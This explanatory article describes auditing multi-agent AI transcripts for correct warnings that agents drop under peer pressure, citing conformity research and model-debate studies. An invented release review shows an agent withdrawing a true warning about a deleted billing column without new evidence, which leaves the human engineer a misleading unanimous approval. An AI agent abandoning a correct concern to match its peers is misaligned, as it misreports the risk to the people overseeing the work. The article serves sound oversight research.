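# Auditing multi-agent AI transcripts for warnings that were raised and later dropped

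## What it means for an AI agent to drop a warning

When several AI models work on a task together, one of them may object to the plan, then drop the objection when others disagree. If the objection was right, the group carries on with a mistake that one of its members had already found, and the final answer rarely shows this. Auditing for dropped warnings means searching the transcripts for such cases, counting them and reporting the serious ones to a person. Researchers have studied this behaviour mostly with exam-style questions, where each answer can be checked against an answer key. There is much less evidence about warnings in real work, such as a software release.

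### Agents, rounds and transcripts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a multi-agent system as "multiple agents (LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop) working together", in a 2025 article quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of text-producing program behind Claude and ChatGPT. "In a loop" means that the model repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and picks its next step. An agent is one running instance of a model that acts or speaks in a task, so five agents may well be five copies of the same model.

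Companies already use groups of AI agents to check software. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a team of agents that searches a proposed code change for bugs in parallel, checks the findings to remove false alarms, and ranks the rest by severity. A human still decides whether to approve the change. Anthropic runs the system on nearly every change to its own code.

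In experiments, agents usually hold discussions in rounds. In a simple version from *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, each answered a multiple-choice question alone. Where they disagreed, each answered again after seeing the other four answers, and a majority vote decided the group's answer. Other designs add more rounds or let the agents write freely to each other.

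*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) defines a transcript as the complete record of a run, including the reasoning steps, tool calls and intermediate states of the environment as well as the final output. But auditors have to work with whatever the operator kept, and some stored transcripts contain only the messages that agents sent each other, without the private reasoning a model may write before it answers.

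### An invented release review

In the following fictional transcript, five agents review a new release of an online shop's software. All five have read the test report, which lists 412 passed tests and no failures. Agent 1 opens with a warning: "The database change in this release deletes the column tax_region. The billing service still reads that column, and our tests don't cover billing." Agent 2 replies that all tests pass. Agent 3 writes that the tests pass and the release is ready to ship, and Agent 4 sees no failures either. Agent 5 asks for a clearer changelog. In the second round Agent 1 writes: "Agreed, the tests pass. I approve." The engineer on duty receives a summary that reads "Approved, 5 of 5", and the billing run fails that night.

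A concern is an agent's stated claim that something in the plan, answer or action is wrong or dangerous. Agent 1's opening message is one. A concern can end in four ways, and any of them could have happened in the same release.

| How the concern ends | What the release transcript would contain | Dropped warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Answered with evidence | A peer searches the billing code, finds no use of the column and posts the result | No |
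| Overruled with stated reasons | A lead agent accepts that tonight's billing run will fail, and writes that a security hole in the old version makes the delay worse | No |
| Withdrawn with no new evidence | Agent 1 writes that it agrees, after replies that never touch the column | Yes |
| Never mentioned again | Agent 1 turns to the changelog, and nobody comes back to the column | Yes |

An AI agent drops a warning when it stops raising a concern that nothing in the transcript has answered. A warning that is overruled does not count as dropped, even when the decision turns out badly, because a later reader can find the reason for overruling it and dispute that reason.

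Overruling and withdrawal are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. A careless auditor would accept "the tests pass" as a reason because it is phrased like one. To avoid this mistake, an auditor can check whether the reply, if true, would make the concern false or outweigh it. Passing tests would do so if they exercised the billing service, but Agent 1 had already pointed out that they did not. The result also wasn't new, since every agent had read the report before the discussion began, and three peers repeating it gave no more reason to drop the warning than one would have.

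An agent can also drop a warning by no longer mentioning it, which leaves no retraction for an auditor to find. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) offers a workable precedent in its study of a false claim that an attacker plants in a chatroom of agents. A second model labels each message by its stance towards the claim, and the labels include endorsing, rejecting, hedging, and ignoring the claim or drifting away from it. The study scores only messages from agents that the claim had reached. An audit needs a similar rule so that it doesn't count a warning as dropped when the agent had no further turn after raising it.

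Some warnings fail without being dropped: an agent may repeat its concern to the end and lose the vote, with no reasons given. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate route to a wrong consensus, in which the dissent is on record but the other agents do not change their positions. This is easier to find than a withdrawal because the dissent still appears in the last round.

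### When giving way is right

If the billing team had stopped using the column a month earlier, Agent 1's concern would have been mistaken, and dropping it would have spared the company a pointless delay. Groups discuss things partly so that members can correct their errors, and an agent that never dropped an objection would be a poor collaborator.

In experiments with answer keys, a change from a correct to an incorrect answer is called a harmful flip (C→W), and a change from an incorrect to a correct one is a beneficial flip (W→C). Hao and colleagues counted 960 cases in which an agent switched to a peer's answer after seeing only the peers' choices, but kept its own answer when asked again without them. Of these switches, 349 were corrections, 295 were new errors, and 316 were from one wrong answer to another. An auditor who flagged every change of mind in that sample would have flagged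 more corrections than new errors. When the researchers tried to keep agents from adopting peers' answers, right or wrong, they suppressed corrections along with errors and found no detectable gain in accuracy.

So an audit has to judge whether a warning was correct as well as whether the agent changed its position, and its main target is the true warning that was dropped. The comparison between exam questions and warnings is loose, though, because a multiple-choice question comes with an answer key. To check the warning about the deleted column, someone has to read the billing code, and many real concerns (a design that may not scale, a contract clause that may not hold) have no quick check. A mistaken concern that an agent withdrew for no reason still counts as dropped under the definition. It matters less, but an auditor may want to note it, since an agent that gives up a false concern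 without evidence might give up a true one the same way.

### Conformity in people and in models

Psychologists call this kind of giving way conformity, and AI researchers have borrowed the term and the basic experiment. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes groups of seven to nine male students who matched the length of a line against three others, aloud and in turn. All but one student in each group worked for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials those students gave the same wrong answer. People judging alone err on this task less than 1% of the time, but the 123 subjects accepted the majority's wrong answer in 36.8% of their selections, although about a quarter of them never yielded. A single opponent had little effect, three had nearly the full effect, and larger majorities added little. With one truthful partner, subjects erred only a quarter as often, but their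 errors rose sharply again when that partner joined the majority.

Asch's subjects gave different reasons for yielding. Some concluded that they must be wrong, while others did not want to spoil the experimenter's results or took their disagreement for a defect that they had to hide. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, turned that variety into a distinction that is still in use. Informational influence is an influence to accept what another person reports "as evidence about reality". Normative influence is an influence to conform with what others expect, and a person can yield to it while disbelieving every word. Deutsch and Gerard reran Asch's task with 101 students and changed the social setting:

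- Face to face, students made on average 7.08 errors in the majority's direction.
- Behind partitions, answering by push-button, they made 5.92.
- Behind the same partitions, but with theatre tickets promised to the most accurate groups, they made 12.47.
- Students behind partitions who first wrote their own judgment on a sheet of paper made 1.37.

The prize gave nobody better information about the lines, so the doubling points to a sense of duty to the group, which seven of the 15 students in that condition mentioned unprompted. The errors that remained behind the partitions point to informational influence. Deutsch and Gerard didn't find this strange, because a person would also give weight to a measuring instrument whose reading contradicted what they saw. In a transcript, "Agreed, the tests pass" could mean that Agent 1 treated its peers' replies as evidence or that it went along with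 the group, and an auditor can't tell which from the words.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, adapted Asch's design to AI agents, with six scripted peers answering before the model under test. The models they tested are now old, but all of them conformed to some degree, and GPT-4o lost about a quarter of its correct answers when the peers were wrong. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tested for normative conformity by using a question with no correct answer. Models voted on whether a room should display apples or bananas, after informal advice from peers who favoured the other fruit. Four of the six models followed the peers more often when the prompt described the vote as public and named, and five did so when the prompt added that the vote would affect later evaluation. These results show that changing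 the prompt changed the votes on a question with nothing at stake, but they do not establish that a model wants approval.

A stronger reason to be careful with the human analogy is that much of what looks like yielding to a group may be a response to repeated text. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) removed the peers from the prompt and left only a wrong answer, repeated six times without attribution. Six small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked to double-check. In the release review, three near-identical messages about passing tests could have swayed Agent 1 whoever had sent them, so "conformity" is best read as a name for the pattern. Asking the agent afterwards would not settle the matter, because Hu and Qu found that models rarely mention the pressure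 that swayed them when they explain their answers. Asch's yielding subjects also all underestimated how often they had conformed.

The direction of the pressure also matters. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), Hu and Qu had open-weight models judge whether texts were safe, then showed them six simulated peers who asserted the opposite verdict. The models switched to "unsafe" in 75.3% of cases and to "safe" in only 16.8%, though the two figures rest on different mixtures of texts and models, and one model switched readily in both directions. In the invented example, Agent 1's peers pushed towards "safe", the direction in which most of these models usually kept their original verdict, so the result is evidence against the example. But judging a text for harm differs from reviewing a database change, and the asymmetry may not carry over. The result does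 suggest that groups of agents may also adopt false alarms from each other, which an audit for dropped warnings would not detect.

When agents do hold back, the group can lose more than one vote. Mansuri and colleagues built a model of this in which each agent has a private belief and makes a public statement, each either right or wrong. An agent that finds the visible majority against it states the majority's answer with probability *c*, and having done so adopts that answer as its own belief with probability *a*. An agent that speaks its mind may instead reconsider when it sees dissent, and these reconsiderations lead towards the right answer at a net rate γ. A small correct minority then grows only if

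(1 − *c*)γ > *ca*, or equivalently *c* < γ / (γ + *a*).

With the researchers' illustrative values, *a* = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the threshold is about 0.55. If agents hide their disagreement more often than that, a group that starts out almost entirely wrong stays wrong, however long it talks. The model reduces every discussion to two options, so it is much simpler than a release review, but it explains why the same kind of group can correct itself in one setting and stay wrong in another.

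### The steps of an audit

An audit takes the release review, or a thousand like it, through five steps.

1. Record. The operator stores the messages, the tool calls and, where the system exposes it, each agent's reasoning. A log that held only "Approved, 5 of 5" would leave nothing to audit. Some evidence is easiest to collect while the agents are still running: in *Believed but Not Said* the researchers put a question to each agent after every round, in a separate call that the other agents never saw.

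2. Detect. A person or a program finds the message in which a concern first appears, follows it through the later messages and assigns one of the four endings.

3. Test the cause. Agent 1 might have changed its mind with no peers at all, as GPT-4o did in more than a third of the cases that Hao and colleagues tested. The auditor therefore puts the question to the agent again without the peers' messages and compares the results.

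4. Judge correctness. Somebody searches the billing code for the column. The failed billing run is evidence too, but many dropped warnings concern failures that have not happened yet.

5. Pass to a person. Software can sort and condense the material for this step. *Transect* (2026), a tool that summarises long agent transcripts, leaves judgements of the agents' performance to a human reviewer. For the release, that reviewer would need Agent 1's two messages, the three replies between them and the line of billing code that reads the column.

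## Counting changes from correct to incorrect answers

For exam-style questions, a program can compare each agent's choice in every round with the answer key. It can then count harmful flips from correct to wrong (C→W), beneficial flips from wrong to correct (W→C), answers that stay correct (C→C), and answers that stay wrong (W→W).

### The transition table and the two rates

Suppose that a set of agents gives 1,000 answers, and that 700 of them are correct before any discussion. The agents then read each other's answers and reply again, with these invented results:

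| | Correct afterwards | Incorrect afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at the start | 630 (C→C) | 70 (C→W) | 700 |
| Incorrect at the start | 90 (W→C) | 210 (W→W) | 300 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

The harmful rate is the share of initially correct answers that changed to incorrect (C→W), here 70 / 700 = 10%. The beneficial rate is the share of initially incorrect answers that changed to correct (W→C), here 90 / 300 = 30%.

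Accuracy rises from 70% to 72%, so an operator who looked only at accuracy would call the discussion a small success and miss the 70 correct answers that agents abandoned. Agents also changed 90 incorrect answers to correct ones, which makes the two kinds of change look almost balanced by count. The rates are more favourable, since an incorrect answer was three times as likely to be corrected as a correct one was to be abandoned. The relevant figures for an audit of dropped warnings are the 70 cases to read and the 10% chance that an agent with a correct answer gave it up.

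The same rates can also go with a fall in accuracy. If 900 of the 1,000 answers had started correct, a harmful rate of 10% would have cost 90 of them, a beneficial rate of 30% would have gained only 30, and accuracy would have dropped from 90% to 84%. For a starting accuracy *p*, a harmful rate *h* and a beneficial rate *b*, the change in accuracy is

(1 − *p*)*b* − *ph*,

which is zero when *p* = *b* / (*b* + *h*). With the invented rates that point is 75%. Agents that start below it gain from the discussion and agents that start above it lose, although they all give way equally often. So a report that discussion lowered accuracy does not by itself show that the agents were easily swayed.

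*Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) combines the two directions in one number, Correction Preference Lift, which compares how readily agents correct a wrong answer with how readily they overturn a right one. This is a reasonable way to compare two discussion designs, but an auditor would still need the table to find out how many correct answers the agents gave up.

### Agents and group majorities

The same table works for a group's majority answer. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) had three copies of a model answer multiple-choice questions separately and then discuss them for three rounds. They call it a collapse when a correct majority becomes incorrect, and a correction when the reverse happens. A panel of GLM-4.6 copies had six collapses and five corrections on 200 questions, so its correct majorities fell from 152 to 151, a drop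 in accuracy of only half a percentage point.

Counting all answer changes, regardless of direction, is no better a guide. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers about equally often (rates of 0.705 and 0.726), but discussion overturned 8.46% of the Llama panel's correct majorities and only 2.15% of Sonnet's. Two other recent commercial models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, had one collapse each in 200 debates.

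Models that reason at length before answering also change their answers in both directions. Li and colleagues tested eleven combinations of reasoning model and task, all using modest-sized open-weight models, and found collapses and corrections in every one. When they raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from low to medium, the collapse rate fell from 3.1% to 2.2% and the correction rate from 16.0% to 12.2%.

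Net accuracy also gives a collapse and a correction equal weight. Li and colleagues used 6,525 saved debates to calculate the effect of keeping each group's first majority answer. That rule would have prevented 251 collapses and lost 804 corrections, so it would be worthwhile only if a collapse did at least 3.2 times as much damage as a missed correction. There is no reason to weight them that way in an exam, but there could be in a release review, because a failed billing run may do far more damage than a needless delay.

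The group table can miss a dropped warning entirely, though. In the invented release review, only Agent 1 objected. The majority favoured the release before and after the discussion, so the group would count as W→W, even though Agent 1 had been right and gave way. A table of individual agents would show one C→W and four W→W. An audit therefore has to count individual agents, and it should also record how many peers shared each agent's starting position.

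### Earlier findings on older models

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, counted changes in individual agents' answers. They formed groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which are all now old models. Each agent answered alone, then revised its answer in two rounds after reading the others' answers and reasoning. They tested ten combinations of the three models on 100 questions from each of three test sets, and repeated everything with five random samples.

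On everyday-knowledge questions, the majority vote was less accurate after discussion in all ten groups, although several drops were smaller than the standard errors. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, seven groups got worse and three improved. The worst result came from a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents, whose accuracy fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. A group with one agent of each kind improved from 57.8% to 63.4%. On school mathematics, six groups improved.

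When Wynn and colleagues pooled the individual changes, more answers had gone from correct to incorrect than from incorrect to correct. These are counts, so they partly depend on how many answers were correct at the start. In an invented example, a group starts with 800 of 1,000 answers correct, then changes 10% of its correct answers to incorrect ones and 30% of its incorrect answers to correct ones. It loses 80 correct answers and gains 60. The finding shows that discussion reduced the total number of correct answers across these groups, but it doesn't show that a correct answer was more likely to become incorrect than an incorrect answer was to become correct.

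A more useful result for an auditor is that agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. Consistent with this, *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports that agents that began in a correct majority finished correct more than 97% of the time. Hu's *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) reports that correct minorities lost the vote in 71% to 100% of cases, though each percentage is based on only about five to 21 cases.

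An average harmful rate can hide this. Suppose that 650 of the 700 correct answers in the first example had at least one peer's support, and that agents abandoned 30 of those. The other 50 had no peer support, and agents abandoned 40 of them. The overall rate is still 10%, but it is under 5% for supported answers and 80% for unsupported ones. Agent 1's answer belongs to the unsupported group, as does any warning that no other agent has thought of.

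Weng and colleagues, whose scripted peers appeared in the first section, built a larger test called BenchForm from 3,299 multiple-choice questions and ran 11 models on it. Their conformity rate has the same denominator as the harmful rate. It is the share of questions a model gets wrong when peers are present, out of those it answers correctly alone. The largest models from five families, one per family, averaged 23.5% when six peers simply gave the same wrong answer, and 31.3% when the peers had been right in earlier rounds before giving a wrong answer.

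The highest average, 47.2%, came from the opposite arrangement, in which the peers had been wrong earlier and were right in the last round. Those models ended up with a wrong answer while their peers were giving the right one. The change is harmful, but an auditor who treated every C→W as conforming to the current majority would misread it.

BenchForm also compares separate runs. The model answers once alone and once in a new conversation after hearing from peers, so in the second run it has no earlier answer of its own to abandon. Some of the difference between the runs will be ordinary instability, since models also change answers without peers. The test is good evidence that peers' answers affect accuracy, but weaker evidence about whether an agent would retract something it had already told the group.

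Results varied widely between models. When their peers were wrong, Qwen2-7B changed 95.3% of the answers it had gotten right alone to incorrect ones, while Qwen2-72B, which is ten times larger, changed 28.9%. When their peers were correct, the two models fixed 98.7% and 56.1% of their errors. The smaller model was copying its peers almost regardless of what they said, which is visible only because Weng and colleagues measured changes in both directions.

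### A direct comparison with simulated peers

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, measured both rates in a single conversation. Four small open-weight models each answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven test sets. The researchers then showed each model short statements without reasons from six simulated peers, such as "I go with (B)", and asked it to answer again.

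There were three versions of the peer group. In the mixed version three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each picked a different wrong one. In the other two versions all six peers agreed, either on the correct answer or on the same wrong answer. The results, in percent, were:

| Model | Harmful rate, mixed peers | Harmful rate, all peers wrong | Beneficial rate, mixed peers | Beneficial rate, all peers correct |
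|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 95.5 | 55.6 | 98.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7 | 61.3 | 24.4 | 39.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5 | 18.4 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 | 79.6 | 44.0 | 59.0 |
| All four | 15.6 | 62.9 | 32.7 | 51.5 |

The harmful rate rose by 47.3 points when peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, while the beneficial rate rose by 18.8 points when they unanimously gave the correct one. Qu and colleagues conclude that these models are easier to mislead than to correct. They caution that the questions a model gets wrong at first are probably harder, and that a peer's answer without an explanation may be enough to make a model change a correct answer but not enough to help it solve a problem it got wrong.

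Part of the gap between 47.3 and 18.8 may also come from the baseline. In the mixed group, the correct answer has more votes than any other, which helps correct models keep their answers and incorrect ones improve. Moving to six wrong peers removes all three correct votes and creates a unanimous majority for a wrong answer, while moving to six correct peers adds to the correct answer's existing lead. The harmful rate of 62.9% doesn't depend on this comparison and matters more for an audit, but it describes small models facing a unanimous group that never gives a reason.

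The experiment also shows why an operator should not try to reduce the harmful rate alone. When Qu and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, the harmful rate with unanimous wrong peers fell from 63.9% to 36.5% (these figures include versions in which one peer had a title such as "team leader"). But the models also became less likely to accept a correct answer. A prompt to reconsider after the discussion lowered the harmful rate to 41.2%, but it also lowered the beneficial rate with unanimous correct peers from 52.7% to 33.4%. This prompt mostly made models return to their first answer, whether or not it was right.

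### Changes that right-or-wrong scoring misses

The W→W cell combines agents that kept the same wrong answer with agents that switched to a different one. When all peers gave the same wrong answer, agents switched to it in 56.8% of the cases where their first answer was wrong. These switches don't change accuracy or either rate, but they affect the group by replacing differing answers, a visible sign of trouble, with a shared error that looks like agreement. An auditor can keep this information by splitting the cell into "same wrong answer" and "different wrong answer".

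The transition table also doesn't show when a wrong answer gets closer to the solution. *Beyond Correctness*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, measured this distance using ConceptARC, a set of puzzles whose answers are two-dimensional grids. The researchers showed a model different combinations of peer answers and tracked how its own answer changed. The model was more likely to revise an answer that was far from the solution, and its revisions of wrong answers tended to move closer to the solution even when they stayed wrong. If an agent went from 40 wrong squares to three, the transition table would still record W→W.

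The same study found that peers could lead a model to abandon a correct answer, particularly when the peers' wrong answer was close to correct. The transition table counts this change the same way as a change to a nonsensical answer, although the two could have very different effects in practice. A small error can still have serious consequences, since one wrong column name is enough to stop a billing run.

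Warnings can also weaken by degrees. Agent 1 might have softened "the billing service still reads that column" to "it may be worth checking billing at some point". It would not have withdrawn the concern, but a reader of the second message would have much less reason to stop the release. A count that sorts warnings only into kept and lost cannot show that this one was weakened.

### Following an answer through several rounds

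A comparison of the first and last rounds leaves out everything in between. In this invented discussion the correct answer is B:

| | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | B | B | B | B | D |
| Agent 2 | B | D | B | D | D |
| Agent 3 | D | D | D | D | D |

Agent 2 makes its first harmful flip in round 1, switching away from the correct answer, B. It returns to B in round 2 and abandons it again in round 3. That leaves Agent 1 as the last correct holder, the only agent still answering B. When Agent 1 flips in round 4, no agent holds B. A reviewer who can read only a small part of the transcript should probably read the message in which Agent 1 abandons B and the replies just before it.

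The harmful rate depends on which rounds are compared. Two answers were correct in the first round and both were incorrect in the last, so comparing those rounds gives a rate of 100%. Comparing each round with the next gives 50%, because agents had a correct answer six times before the final round and changed it to an incorrect one three times. A report should therefore state which comparison it uses.

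*Should we be going MAD?* (2023), an early comparison of debate methods, already logged the first round in which an agent was correct, whether it changed its answer, and whether any agent in the group had been right. It also included a measure called "Bullied by Other", for agents that others had pushed into changing their answers.

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) reports both rates between successive rounds for groups of ten copies of a small model. On hard arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 6.9% of its correct answers and corrected 18.8% of its wrong ones, while Ministral-3-8B abandoned 70.0% and corrected 10.7%.

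They also measured what they call oracle accuracy, the share of questions on which at least one agent had the correct answer. For Ministral this was 53.0%, while the group's vote was correct on only 20.7%. So in about a third of the problems, an agent had the correct answer but the group did not choose it. These problems have numerical solutions, so a lucky guess is unlikely. The measure is less informative on multiple-choice questions, because with ten agents and four options, at least one agent will often guess correctly.

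Most changes happen early. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven AI judges saw each other's verdicts and short extracts of their reasoning. In the first round of discussion, 11.8% of individual verdicts flipped, compared with 0.7% and 0.1% in the next two. The share of items on which all seven agreed rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round. An operator who stored only the later rounds would find almost no disagreement to audit, so the most important answers to keep are those the agents give before seeing each other's.

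Late flips still occur. Of the 253 collapses that Li and colleagues traced, 58.9% began in the first round of discussion, 18.6% in the second and 22.5% in the third. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), 94% to 99% of the three-agent groups that had disagreed at first were unanimous after twelve rounds. In shorter runs that began with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement, the group settled on the original majority's answer on 73% to 83% of questions. These figures do not show how often the lone agent had been right.

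### Counting without an answer key

All of these counts require a program to read each position as one of several options. Even in an exam, this takes some judgement. The program that Li and colleagues used looked for phrases such as "Final Answer: B" and, if it found none, took the last valid letter in the message. When they removed that last rule, 55 of 957 debates (5.7%) moved to a different cell of the transition table. The six collapses in the GLM-4.6 panel were only 3% of its questions, so how a program reads answers can matter as much as the effect it is meant to measure. Warnings in ordinary work are much harder to classify. If Agent 1 had written "I approve, but somebody should look at billing", two careful people might disagree about whether it had dropped its concern.

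Counting these changes also requires knowing which answers were correct. Hu tested whether signals from the model itself could replace the answer key, using AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Across six model families, the best signals of a model's own correctness scored between 0.64 and 0.89. A classifier that tried to identify harmful changes from the models' written reasons for changing their answers scored 0.46. An agent's explanation is therefore unlikely to show a reviewer whether the agent was right to change its answer.

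If an operator relies on later incidents to supply the missing answers, the harmful rate will come out too high, because correct warnings that people act on leave less evidence than correct warnings that agents drop. The failed billing run shows that Agent 1's warning was correct. If Agent 1 had held out and the team had postponed the release, no billing run would have failed, and perhaps nobody would have learned whether the warning was true. The rate's denominator would therefore leave out many of the successful warnings.

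An operator can use ordinary transcripts to count how often agents withdraw a concern or stop mentioning it. But to estimate how often this is harmful, someone has to check a sample of concerns, including ones the agents never dropped, against the code, contract or data they refer to.

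## Separating peer influence from ordinary answer changes

In the invented release review, Agent 1 withdrew its warning after its peers replied, but it might have done so without them. The transcript contains only the discussion that took place, so to learn whether the peers made a difference, an auditor has to find out what the agent does without them.

### Private answers before and after a debate

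Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) made an early version of this comparison in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation* by interviewing agents individually before and after a group debate. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old OpenAI model, and gave each agent a nationality to represent. Groups of five debated survey questions about international relations.

In groups that began with four agents against one, 53% of the lone dissenters gave a different opinion in the second interview, but so did 46% of the agents in the majority. The dissenters' changes may therefore not all be due to the majority's influence. Even when all five agents started with the same opinion, 29% of agents ended with a different one. Many of these agents probably followed an idea that came up in the debate, since 84% of them finished on the group's final position. Across the debates, 15.6% of the opinions in the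 second interviews are harder to explain because they matched neither the earlier interviews nor anything an agent had said in the discussion.

Baltaji and colleagues did not interview any agents twice without a debate in between, so their figures can't show how many of the lone dissenters would have changed their answers anyway.

### Asking the same agent again without its peers

Hao and colleagues supplied the missing comparison. They gave five copies of GPT-4o 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU test, and kept the 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Five agents and 1,040 questions make 5,200 agent-question pairs. For each pair, the researchers asked for a second answer under three conditions, in separate calls:

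1. Self-reflection: the agent saw the question and its own first answer, with a request to reconsider.
2. Positions only: the agent also saw which answer each of the four peers had chosen.
3. Positions with reasoning: the agent saw the peers' answers and their written reasoning.

Every prompt used the same request to reconsider, and none mentioned a majority or the peers' reliability. Agents changed 37.0% of their answers after self-reflection, 46.9% after seeing their peers' positions, and 50.6% after seeing those positions with reasoning.

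Subtracting the first figure from the second would put the effect of the peers' positions at about ten points. But some agents changed only when they were alone and others only when they saw their peers, and a subtraction lets these cancel out. Hao and colleagues instead followed each pair through all three conditions. Let *a* be the agent's first answer, *s* its answer under self-reflection and *p* its answer after seeing positions. An agent shows strict conformity when *s* = *a*, *p* ≠ *a*, and *p* is an answer that one of its peers had given. The rate is

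strict conformity = (pairs that meet all three requirements) / (pairs with *s* = *a*) = 960 / 3,277 = 29.3%.

The denominator excludes the agents that changed their answers with no peers, because their later changes need no peer to explain them. The 5,200 pairs divide as follows:

| What the agent did | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer under self-reflection | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Stable alone, adopted a peer's answer after seeing positions | 960 | 18.5% |
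| Resisted positions, adopted a peer's answer after seeing reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Kept its answer throughout | 1,687 | 32.4% |
| Other patterns | 143 | 2.8% |

When agents could see their peers' positions, they adopted a peer's answer in 2,141 cases. In 1,181 of those cases, more than half, the same agent also changed its answer with no peers to influence it. An ordinary log would contain only one of the three conditions, so an auditor relying on it would probably attribute all 2,141 changes to the peers. The self-reflection control also reduces the number of harmful flips, in which an agent abandoned a correct answer for a peer's wrong one, from 501 to 295.

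The control doesn't rule out peer influence in the other 206. An agent that was going to change its answer anyway may still have chosen a particular wrong answer because its peers had chosen it.

### How often agents change their answers alone

The 37% figure comes from one model on one set of questions. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.91% of its answers under self-reflection, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07%. Each figure covers only the questions on which copies of that model disagreed, so the two models faced different questions. The rates also varied by question set. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek's rate was 40% and Qwen's was 53%.

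Qwen3-Plus also changed its answers less often when it saw its peers' positions (47.8%) than when it didn't (74.1%). Subtracting the second rate from the first would put peer influence at -26 points, yet the model still adopted a peer's answer in 38.7% of the cases where it had kept its answer when working alone. Seeing its peers' answers may have stabilized some of this model's answers while changing others.

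The wording of the control matters too. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when Hao and colleagues asked it to "answer this question again", and 16.7% when they asked it to "reconsider". An auditor who picks the more suggestive wording will attribute more changes to ordinary instability and fewer to peer influence. The researchers also asked GPT-4o each question three times with identical prompts, no earlier answer in view, and the temperature (which controls randomness in word choice) set to zero. At least one of the three answers differed on 31% of the questions.

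Because of this randomness, a single control run can be misleading. Suppose an agent abandons its answer in 30% of runs, whatever it reads. The chance that it keeps the answer in the control run and abandons it in the run with peers is 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%. If its new answer happens to match a peer's, it counts as a case of strict conformity, although the peers had no effect. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the opposite error is also possible, because an agent that changes its answer by chance in the control run isn't counted, even if its peers would have swayed it. Several runs of each kind would reduce both errors.

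### Whether peers mislead more than they correct

The first version of the paper, from June 2026, described conformity as "predominantly harmful" and reported that 63.6% of the 960 cases went from correct to wrong. In the current version, only 295 of the same cases went from correct to wrong, while 349 went from wrong to correct and 316 went from one wrong answer to another. The correct-to-wrong and wrong-to-wrong cases add up to 611, which is 63.6% of 960. The first version had evidently counted every switch that ended on a wrong answer as harmful, including those by agents that were already wrong.

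The revised analysis also accounts for whether an agent had a correct peer to follow. Of the 1,466 agents that were correct and stable alone, 20.1% adopted a wrong answer. Of the 1,811 that were wrong and stable alone, 19.3% adopted the correct answer, but 891 of them had no correct peer. Among the 920 that had at least one, the share was 37.9%. Every correct agent had a wrong peer, since the study kept only questions on which the agents disagreed.

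Correct agents also tended to have more company, which makes any agent less likely to switch. Hao and colleagues therefore compared agents with equal numbers of supporters. These are the results when agents saw positions only:

| Peers who shared the agent's first answer | Correct agents that adopted a wrong answer | Wrong agents that adopted the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 60.1% |
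| 1 | 41.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 34.0% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 18.9% |

Weighting each row by its number of agents gives about 24% for harmful adoption and 33% for beneficial adoption. So in this setting, agents were more likely to accept a correction than an error when a correct peer was available.

That seems to contradict Qu and colleagues, whose models abandoned correct answers more readily than they fixed wrong ones (62.9% against 51.5%) when the peers were unanimous. But each of those models was alone against six peers, so the closest comparison is the first row of the table, where the rates are similar and differ in the same direction. The eight-point gap in that row could be chance, since it comes from 98 correct and 178 wrong agents. When GPT-4o also saw its peers' reasoning, though, the gap grew to 20 points, with 95.9% of the lone correct agents giving way, against 75.8% of the lone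 wrong ones.

Several other differences could contribute to the disagreement. Qu and colleagues tested only small models and did not exclude agents that would have changed their answers anyway. In one of their conditions, all six simulated peers wrote only that they were unsure. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each still changed 44% of their answers, while Qwen2.5-7B changed 7%. These changes can't be conformity to a peer's answer, because no peer gave one. Some of the harmful rate for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B is therefore probably ordinary instability.

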